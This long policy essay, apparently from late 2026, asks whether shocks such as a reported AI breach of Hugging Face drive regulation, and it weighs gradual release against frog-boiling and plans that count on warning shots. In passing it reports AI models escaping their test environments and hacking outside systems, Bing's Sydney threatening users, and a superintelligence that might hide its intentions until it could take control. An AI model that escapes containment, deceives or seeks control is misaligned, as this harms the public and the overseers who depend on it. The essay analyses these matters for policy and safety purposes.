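Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the time Amodei (2026) published his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposed that a future law should require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, had also recommended making evaluators compulsory. A voluntary measure can thus become the model for a law, though the company that designs the measure can also influence how demanding the law will be.

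The agreements with China are harder to assess. Axios reported in September that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

### Why people listened to Coxon

Little of what Coxon said was new. Jan Leike, who was much better known in the field than Coxon, criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he resigned in 2024, but paddo's figures imply that his posts got only about 6 million views. Kahn, summarising an article by his Fortune colleague Nick Lichtenberg, suggests that the public was readier to listen in 2026 because people had read about the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, and many had used AI agents themselves. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally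 went mainstream*, likewise thought the change was in people's willingness to believe the message.

If this is right, gradual exposure can make a later shock more effective, as it did in the simple model of concern. Someone who has watched an agent book a trip or write a program may more easily imagine an agent doing something its owner did not want.

But Kahn's explanation combines gradual exposure, through the use of agents, with a shock, the breach. If the breach accounted for most of the public's preparation, that would suggest that one shock prepares people for the next, whatever they experience in between.

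There are also other explanations. Kahn mentions that Anthropic was about to go public and OpenAI was moving towards it, which made the accusations more newsworthy. Coxon's colleagues and his former chief executive largely agreed with him in public, so journalists could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled employee. View counts also measure how widely X spread the posts, not how many people they persuaded. Polls give only mixed evidence that fear of AI rose over the summer. A survey could test the explanation by comparing how the warnings affected people who did and did not use AI agents.

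### What insiders were used to

An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Booth, said of the breach, "Externally, this feels like a big warning shot," but added that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Models had escaped from their test environments before, and staff had tried to fix the weakness each time. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another model, used internally, after the model escaped its restricted environment.

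This could be baseline shift, in which staff come to accept small failures as part of the job. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited both technology companies and systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that the two industries have very different ideas of what is safe. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

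The employee's words can also be read more favourably. Organisations learn from small failures by fixing each weakness as it appears, which is part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. The employee did not sound complacent, and warned that nobody could fix every weakness a creative AI might find. One anonymous comment cannot show how most of the staff felt, but it suggests that frequent small incidents had not led the company to make changes big enough to prevent a large one.

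Coxon's case suggests that exposure does not always dull concern. He had spent three years inside the two companies and became alarmed enough to leave. Dan Selsam, who was still working to make OpenAI's models more capable, warned in September that slowing down would not be enough. Familiarity apparently made some insiders more worried and others less so. If the most worried insiders resign, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

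The two accounts are compatible because they concern people with different kinds of exposure. The public had mostly used agents that worked, so learning that some had gone badly wrong in the breach contradicted their experience. OpenAI's staff had already seen many failures that did little harm, so one more may have stood out less to some of them.

### Strong shocks, weak results?

One can make a good case from 2026 that institutions respond poorly even to shocks. AI models broke into a real company, the heads of leading developers asked for a slowdown, and most Americans told pollsters they wanted rules. Yet more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Congress had passed none of the bills it had ready, and the White House had settled for a voluntary accord.

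How weak this seems depends partly on what a critic thinks was needed. Sacks said the accord showed companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks even Amodei's plan falls far short. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so it wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

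The main reply is that it is too early to judge. By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same point after ChatGPT's launch, Italy had issued its order and China had published a draft, but most of the other measures of 2023 came later. The American companies' voluntary commitments came 233 days after the launch, while the 2026 accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Of the famous shocks from earlier technologies, only thalidomide led to a law in less time than has passed since the breach. Most state legislatures had also adjourned by July.

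The comparison with 2023 makes governments look better than they should, though, because they had far less to work with then, and three years of experience with AI should have made them faster. The calendar doesn't fully excuse Congress either, since it was in session in September. Congress had a widely discussed problem and several written solutions, but too little political agreement, which waiting alone does not produce. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was missing: Trump opposed new rules, many Republicans feared falling behind China, and supporters of regulation disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones.

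Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the change of majority, which had little to do with AI, may be as important a cause as the breach and the September warnings, which the law's supporters will probably credit.

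Europe can respond under existing law. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which had set that date in 2024. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the act. If the Commission overcomes that objection, it will respond to the shocks of 2026 with rules that legislators expanded after ChatGPT's release.

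## Would smoother releases weaken the response?

Some AI safety advocates argue that gradual release could leave society with dangerous systems without ever getting a clear warning, because each improvement would be too small to startle anyone. They call this getting "frog boiled", after the fable of the frog that stays in a pot while someone slowly heats the water. They think ChatGPT got people's attention because it surprised them, and that a steady flow of slightly better models might not.

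*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the image of the boiling frog to the dangers themselves, describing small, connected disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes it to collapse. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who wait to see the effects of exponential progress "will inevitably respond too late".

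The full argument has four premises:

1. Institutions act mainly after shocks.
2. A shock's force depends on how far an event departs from what people expect.
3. Small, frequent releases keep expectations close to reality.
4. Steady adaptation does not make up for the action that shocks would have prompted.

If all four are true, smooth releases make each new system less disruptive but also remove the alarm that would have made institutions prepare for later ones. Gradual release would then need to come with something else that prompts institutions to act. It would not follow that developers should startle people on purpose, and the advocates who warn about frog-boiling say they do not want anyone to cause a shock.

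### How much institutions depend on shocks

Premise 1 is much better supported for attention than for adopted measures. Attention jumped in 2023, but Chinese regulators revised their rules step by step, and American states passed deepfake laws as the harm grew. Many disasters have also led to no reform.

But the argument needs only the weaker premise that some valuable measures would have come much later, or never, without a shock. The European ban on nudification apps, which legislators added after the Grok scandal, is a good candidate.

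### Surprise and the size of the reaction

Expectations affect how people react. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Mowshowitz wrote that many people had grown far more alarmed about that summer's breach as details emerged. He thought this made sense given what they had previously believed about AI's abilities and how closely the companies supervised their models. He had earlier remarked that the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 depended heavily on its exact timing relative to other models.

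Even so, premise 2 is not strong enough as it stands. Suppose that AI improves by 12 units in a year and that people's expectations catch up with reality at every release. Monthly releases then cause twelve surprises of 1 unit, and a single release at the end of the year causes one surprise of 12. The total reaction depends on how reactions grow with surprise:

| Reaction to each surprise | Total for twelve surprises of 1 | Total for one surprise of 12 |
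|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its size | 12 | 12 |
| Proportional to its square | 12 | 144 |
| Proportional to its square root | 12 | About 3.5 |

Of the cases considered, splitting a large surprise into smaller ones weakens the response only in the middle one, where large surprises have a disproportionate effect. Splitting would also weaken the response if institutions ignored surprises below a certain size or, as in the simple model of fading concern, forgot each one before the next arrived. Both are plausible for a legislature with a crowded agenda. The experiments with AI headlines cannot show whether splitting weakens the response, because they did not vary how surprising the news was.

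Familiarity may even strengthen the reaction to a later event, as experience with AI agents may have done for Jacob Coxon's warnings.

### Whether small releases prevent surprises

OpenAI's recollection that the Turing test "went whooshing by" supports premise 3, but the rest of the record mostly counts against it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the leading developer's frontier releases came a median of one week after a rival's. The public has therefore had a nearly constant supply of new models, yet the events of 2026 still shocked people.

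One reason is that small improvements can add up to a sudden change in what a system is good for. Suppose an AI agent must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task only 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, at 95% it does so 60% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. A developer could release a model at each of these levels and describe each improvement as modest, but a user would see a tool that usually failed become one that usually worked.

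People also learn from releases mainly how products behave in ordinary use. Someone who had used ChatGPT every day for three years would have learned little about what an unreleased model might do in a security test with some safeguards turned off. ChatGPT's launch had already shown that a popular product can itself be a shock, even when the technical advance is small.

Frequent releases may also bore people. Someone who stops following the news after the twentieth new model will have an increasingly outdated idea of what AI can do. In that case, the small steps would only postpone a surprise and make it larger.

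### Whether steady adaptation makes up the difference

Smaller steps do not by themselves slow progress. In the invented example, AI improves by 12 units in a year whether the developer releases it monthly or all at once. With monthly releases, institutions see each unit of progress an average of five and a half months earlier. This helps a publisher that can change its rules within weeks much more than a school system that needs years.

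Soon after OpenAI set out its case for gradual releases, Scott Alexander (2023) argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until people had fully adapted to it and only then release another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought there were "lots of better plans" than either secrecy or full speed. If he is right, releases came often enough to become routine for the public, but too quickly to give institutions the time to adjust that was supposed to justify them.

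Competition makes it hard for firms to delay releases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models releases as a race between two rival firms. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual revenue, each firm releases one to two months after the other, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. When a release costs 4% to 6%, the gap grows to five to six months, and the lead changes two or three times a year. So a regulator that required an expensive safety review before every release might cause fewer but larger releases, unless the review also slowed the underlying research.

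Institutions have a mixed record of adapting steadily without a shock. States have been extending one another's laws on frontier models, but the European committee writing standards for the AI Act missed its deadline.

Other critics would reject premise 4 because they think little would be lost. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". If so, ordinary adaptation may be enough, and a scare could push institutions into doing too much. The frog-boiling argument therefore matters most to people who already believe AI could become catastrophic.

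### The case for gradual release

The best reply to the argument is that the likely alternatives to smooth release may be worse. A company that worked in secret until it had a far more powerful system would also cause a shock, but perhaps too late for anyone to act on it. Alexander attributes a version of this reasoning to supporters of fast progress. They argue that an AI will at some point do something frightening enough to produce a concerted response from governments, and that it would be much better for this to happen five years before anyone builds an uncontrollable system than five months before.

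This reply accepts that institutions need alarm, whereas Altman hoped to avoid it. Both defences lead to the same release schedule, but success means something different in each.

Another argument is that early progress prevents a later leap. As Alexander describes it, researchers who work hard now will find most of the efficient methods, so further progress will have to wait for larger computers, which are expensive and hard to hide. If researchers hold back, an advanced AI might discover those methods itself and improve very quickly before anyone notices. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* grants that a long wait followed by slow progress would be safer still. The case for starting early is that it may make slow progress more likely, partly because today's leading companies may coordinate better than whoever would replace them.

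Alexander doubted these arguments because they depend on companies becoming cautious later and governments responding well to a crisis. The arguments also support doing research early, which a company could do without selling the results to the public.

Defenders of gradual release have a stronger case when they argue that experience improves rules. The EU and China had both drafted rules before ChatGPT appeared, and both had to write new provisions once people were using the technology.

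Developers learn from use too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed, which appeared when staff began using a model designed for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But only people inside the company had used the model, so the episode is good evidence for trying systems out in small steps and much weaker evidence that the public has to take part.

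The claim that alarm produces bad or short-lived rules has mixed support. New York's quick block on ChatGPT didn't last, but neither did the approach to younger students that the city later spent years preparing. Stack Overflow wrote its ban within days and kept it. A rule's survival seems to depend more on political opposition and the practical problem it addresses than on how quickly it was written.

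In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, rejects the choice between smooth and sudden release. It argues that if extinction is a real possibility, developers should wait to build superintelligence until they know how to do it safely, because people can learn only from mistakes they survive. Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to iterative deployment, but only if a developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

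### Shocks also speed up companies

A shock can make AI more dangerous as well as better regulated, because rivals and investors also react to it. Fortune reported in March 2023 that ChatGPT's launch had "kicked off" an arms race among the big technology companies. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that staff on Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day.

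Google's safety reviews apparently suffered. Its head of AI governance overruled her own team's risk assessment in March 2023, shortly before Bard's public launch, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. She and other senior leaders had decided that a limited, experimental release with extra guardrails was acceptable. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that Google also created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. It contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar.

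It is less clear how much time the race saved. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He has some reason to make the gap sound small, since Google had been widely seen as the leader in AI research.

Investors also moved money towards the kind of AI that ChatGPT had made famous. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found that private funding for generative AI nearly octupled in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while total private investment in AI fell.

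After DeepSeek released R1, many investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. People used both open and closed models more, and several other Chinese companies released competing models. Much of this growth might have happened without R1, but the shock did not slow the industry down.

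Governments can join a race too. Less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the US Congress passed a large spending programme for science and language education. Americans had known about earlier Soviet advances, but Sputnik made them feel that they were losing, and they responded by trying to go faster.

Companies usually respond before governments. Google declared a "code red" three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, while Britain took eleven months to open its AI Safety Institute. Smoother releases might therefore lead to less regulation but also less racing among rivals, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on what the shock reveals. ChatGPT and Sputnik showed rivals something they wanted, whereas the breach of Hugging Face revealed a failure, and OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks.

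Smoother releases would not end the race between AI companies, because a rival acts on a much smaller surprise than a legislature does. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Goldman reported that the company would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT. Gemini 3 was a strong competitor, but it did not change how the public thought about AI.

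### Alarm without release

A company can separate the release of a system from the news about it, though the frog-boiling argument treats them as the same thing. Anthropic, for example, published a 244-page report on Mythos without releasing the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, explains that the company gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models. This gave officials a reason to worry and some of the people who could fix the problem a chance to start, without giving millions of users the model.

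OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post on safety that it might similarly limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed rather than the AI itself.

Outsiders may reasonably suspect that a company calling its product dangerous is advertising it. A costly signal, an idea CSET applies to AI, is more believable than words alone because the sender loses something by sending it or by failing to live up to it. A company that withholds a finished model sends such a signal, because it gives up sales. It would be more convincing still if independent testers could examine the model and publish their findings.

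Disclosures may have less effect as they become common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about an article in *TIME*, says that leading companies are increasingly restricting access to their most capable models. The tenth model that a company calls too dangerous to release may alarm people much less than Mythos did.

Some advocates who worry that institutions won't respond to gradual change suggest that government testing institutes publish one prominent report every six months instead of a steady stream of troubling test results. AI releases could then stay small while the news about them arrived in larger pieces. The institutes would need an exception for urgent findings, since holding back a serious result for five months would delay the response the reports are meant to prompt.

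### What would overturn the argument

Premise 3 is the weakest. Developers have released models at a rapid pace since 2023, yet people's expectations still lagged so far behind that the events of 2026 shocked them. Also, most of the main shocks since 2022 were not model releases.

That is little comfort to defenders of iterative deployment, because they also assume that releases keep people's expectations up to date. If releases leave those expectations badly out of date, people will still be alarmed, but much of the promised preparation will not have happened.

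Researchers could test premise 3 by asking regular users of AI and people who rarely use it to predict which tasks current models can do, then checking the answers. If regular users were no more accurate, exposure would not be keeping expectations close to reality. Researchers could also interview the same people after the next incident to see whether those with more accurate expectations were less alarmed, as premise 2 implies.

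Researchers could test premise 4 by comparing abilities that AI gained gradually with abilities that seemed to arrive at once. They would need to choose the abilities before looking at any laws, match them by how much harm they could do, and count the binding measures that governments adopted within, say, three years. If governments acted as quickly and as firmly on the gradual ones, the argument would fail, because steady adaptation would have produced the same response without shocks.

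## AI safety plans that count on a warning shot

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect some event to alarm governments, even if developers release their models gradually. They hope for a warning shot that persuades people to act while they still can. Some want it to trigger rules agreed beforehand, some would use it to seek a treaty or a pause, and others treat its absence as a reason to wait.

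### Rules agreed in advance

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the most cautious version in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains it. A developer or government promises that specific protections will be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. If the protections are not ready, the developer will delay the model's release or further development.

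His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be a model that gives someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10% chance of success. The developer of such a model could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and would also have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

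Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers mostly give models easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is probably far from the tripwire, but if it does well, the developer can assume the tripwire is near and act early.

This plan depends on a test result, so it can work without public alarm. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can also support the same commitment, because those who think the danger is remote expect it to require little more than testing. OpenAI's first pause in August 2026 may be an example, though it is unclear how much the company's existing policy prompted it and how much the breach of Hugging Face did.

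Governments have begun to adopt the idea of risk thresholds. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find versions of it in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. A voluntary Chinese framework has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to set thresholds too. They compare this requirement to building codes that help prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

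Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he accepts that early promises may need an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. He also thinks if-then commitments are poorly suited to risks that build up through many small incidents. They can therefore replace public alarm when a model gains an identifiable dangerous ability, but they are much less useful in a creeping crisis.

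It is also unclear whether anyone would honour the trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done everything on that list, and the paper argues that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. No company broke such a promise, because none had made one. But the example suggests that a threshold can seem less alarming by the time a model reaches it, which is a good reason to write it down early and have someone other than the developer enforce it.

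### The moment to seek a pause or a treaty

Other plans do need public alarm. Their supporters think governments will not agree to an international treaty or a pause in AI development until an event makes the danger feel real. *Warning Shots* states the premise: "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." Its author knew his habits were unhealthy but changed them only after a bad blood test result. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since biologists agreed in the 1970s to restrict their own genetic experiments before any accident.

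Some advocates have listed work to do before a warning shot. They want testing and incident reporting that would detect one, draft laws and treaties, and good relations with officials in several countries. They also want a plan for the first 72 hours, because they think people tend to keep believing the first plausible explanation of a crisis. This preparation fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

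In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) suggest that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if they were ready beforehand. Their precedent is the United States' overthrow of the Iraqi government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks, but the overthrow happened because some American officials already wanted it. The precedent also shows a danger in this strategy, since people with a prepared plan can use a shock to carry it out even if the plan has little to do with the shock.

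### A reason to wait

Expecting a warning shot can also serve as a reason to do little for now. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, objected to people who said AGI was too far away for useful safety work. In his view, they were proposing to wait for an unspecified event that would signal to everyone that it was time to start. He thought anyone with a serious plan to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when.

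The case for waiting is stronger for laws, which can do harm if legislators write them before they understand the problem. Before the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. In September 2026 he gave the breach as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. He changed his position when he thought the evidence had arrived, though an executive can change his mind much more easily than a legislature can pass a law.

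### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's main argument began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. If the students in each group had decided independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time. Instead, each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

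Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but that people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it and they won't look foolish. He expected AI to produce plenty of evidence of danger but no equivalent of the alarm, because people could always dispute what any particular advance meant.

Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

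Events since then partly support him. The 2023 extinction statement did some of what a fire alarm does, because the heads of three leading AI companies signed it and its organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. But when people building the technology gave new warnings in September 2026, President Trump still called the warnings a hoax.

### The lesson of COVID-19

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) doubted that governments would respond well even to an obvious warning. In early 2021 he had urged fellow campaigners to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly, should have been easy after COVID-19, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work and governments often paid for it. By October 2022 he judged that campaigners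 had achieved "approximately nothing". In his view, a ban on dangerous AI research would be much harder, because companies expect enormous profits from it.

One problem with the comparison is that nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. Officials who thought it had spread from animals had less reason to see the pandemic as a warning about research. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which would help against a virus from any source.

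Soares may also have judged too early. By August 2025, he and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though they saw almost no coordination between countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo also replied to Soares that governments can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. Others in the discussion suggested limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. But one participant recalled a finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had limited military value and industry could replace CFCs, but many companies and governments want more powerful AI.

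The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah said they had not been counting on governments. They hoped a warning shot would lead AI companies to take the risk more seriously and do more to control their models. OpenAI's pauses and new security rules in 2026 fit this hope much better than Congress's record does. But a company's fear of its rivals limits what it can do alone.

### Sydney, a disputed warning

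In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users, told others it loved them and begged to be freed. It called itself Sydney during long conversations. Some observers thought this was the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* made that claim in its title, and *Bing’s threats are a warning shot* made a similar one. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #1* that people who had not been alarmed about AI before were now "freaking out".

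Microsoft treated Sydney's behaviour as a fault it could patch. People set the chatbot's words to music and turned them into jokes, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry once they see one are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. Early failures will look clumsy or funny because the systems are still too weak to do much harm. Each time nothing terrible happens, people become more confident that nothing will. Engineers call this form of baseline shift the normalisation of deviance, and after a major accident, investigators often find a long series of ignored near misses.

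In research involving the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock, sceptics about AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this only to 0.25% after a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. So an event that others would see as an unmistakable warning might barely change their minds.

But Gwern's argument does not rule out warning shots. Gwern assumes that a warning shot does no real harm, whereas most of the plans would also count a smaller disaster as one. People can also agree beforehand on what counts as a warning shot, as in an if-then commitment, which makes it harder to explain one away later.

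### A warning about the wrong danger

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence would give no warning, because it would not try to take control until it could succeed. Any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

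They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the likely causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong inside it.

The breach of Hugging Face is some evidence that people need not draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. The models involved were far from superintelligent, so a weaker system can reveal the kind of danger that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, even if people then disagree about how serious it is.

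### Which events would lead to action

Some advocates of halting AI development have tried to predict which events would produce a useful response. They think an event must come early enough, be sudden, vivid and surprising, and lead people to blame AI and turn against its further development. They also think a workable policy must already be available.

Even a terrible event could fail as a warning. After a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI had helped someone make the virus, especially if that person had spread the work across several models and accounts. Many people would also want more powerful AI to help find a vaccine. A cyberattack on a power or water company might be easier to trace to AI, but the obvious response would be to buy AI tools for defence.

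Past cyberattacks suggest that ordinary disruption draws more attention than technical sophistication. In 2021, a ransomware attack on an American pipeline company led to fuel shortages and panic buying, although it did not damage the pipeline. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little impression outside the security field.

Campaigners for a pause also argue that people will recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. If an AI system killed patients in several hospitals, early reports might blame a power cut at one and faulty software at another, and most people might have lost interest by the time investigators found the real cause. By contrast, ChatGPT's launch surprised many people because they already had a firm idea of what computers could not do.

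### Multiplying the chances

A plan that relies on a warning shot needs several things to go right. A simple calculation multiplies their probabilities:

chance of success = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

Here *a* is the chance that a shock comes in time, *b* that people read it correctly, *c* that a good measure is ready, and *d* that governments adopt the measure and it lasts. The figures in this table are invented.

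| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: a shock comes in time | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *b*: people read it correctly | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| *c*: a good measure is ready | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| *d*: governments adopt it and it lasts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **All four** | **24%** | **40%** |

The whole plan would probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. Preparation helps a good deal in this example, but it doesn't make a shock more likely.

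The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. A government with its own AI experts is more likely both to understand an event and to have a measure ready, which would raise the chance of success above 24%. But the earliest events may be the least convincing, so a shock that comes in time may be harder to interpret correctly. If we know only that each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all four could be anywhere from zero to 70%. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded avoids this problem, but these estimates are harder to make.

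Two people gave estimates in reply to Soares in 2022. Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, estimated the chance that warning shots would prevent an AI disaster that would otherwise happen. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would occur, 50% that advocates would have a good plan, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would change the outcome. The product is about 0.66%, which he considered quite high for such a difficult problem.

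Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that AI developers would become more cautious and move resources to safety research, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. His figures imply a less than 5.6% chance that all three would happen. Both men wrote quickly and had different plans in mind, since Larsen's relied mainly on researchers. If the breach of Hugging Face counts as a warning shot, Lifland's first estimate looks much better than Larsen's. They disagreed most about whether the response would be enough, which the breach has not settled.

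### What people said after July 2026

In a report on 26 August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" to itself and the world, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the danger had gone from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened", so people who had wanted proof could now help plan a response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* noted that little about the breach was new and suggested that it was more useful to ask why it had made such an impression.

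People still disagreed about what the warning was. Cris Thomas, of the software security company Semgrep, told Muncaster that the story was not about an AI going rogue, because people had designed the experiment and lowered the guardrails. Some safety advocates feared that governments would waste the warning by regulating cybersecurity and overlooking the loss of control.

Some companies responded by defending open models, whose safeguards users can sometimes remove. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. Nvidia then launched an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyberdefence. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself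 and had turned to Chinese ones. This gave the companies a real problem to cite, though Platformer considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. The advocates had predicted a similar response to cyberattacks, with people calling for more AI to defend against AI.

*Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argued that companies should have acted years earlier but that "the second best time is now". It proposed outside auditors for models used internally, compulsory logs of what untested models do, and reports on every serious incident. *We have been warned* criticised people for thanking OpenAI for disclosing the attack, because the police already had a report of it and a cover-up would have looked far worse.

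Amodei and OpenAI changed their plans most clearly, with OpenAI altering how it contains and reviews its models. Many people who had written about warning shots kept their earlier views. Soares, who had already wanted to stop the development of more powerful AI, saw the breach as further reason to do so. Other advocates of a halt still thought it plausible that no event would ever produce an adequate response.

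### Why nobody should hope for one

A warning shot may kill people, and those who plan for one generally insist that they don't want it to happen. Some campaigners find even the phrase "hoping for warning shots" callous, because they work to prevent such disasters. Others prefer the term "windows of opportunity", which don't have to involve any harm.

Deliberately causing an incident would be worse than waiting for one. It could injure someone or get out of control, and if people learned who was responsible, they would have good reason to distrust later warnings. Advocates can also do damage by exaggerating ambiguous test results to create alarm. Controlled demonstrations and honest reports of real failures can inform officials without these risks.

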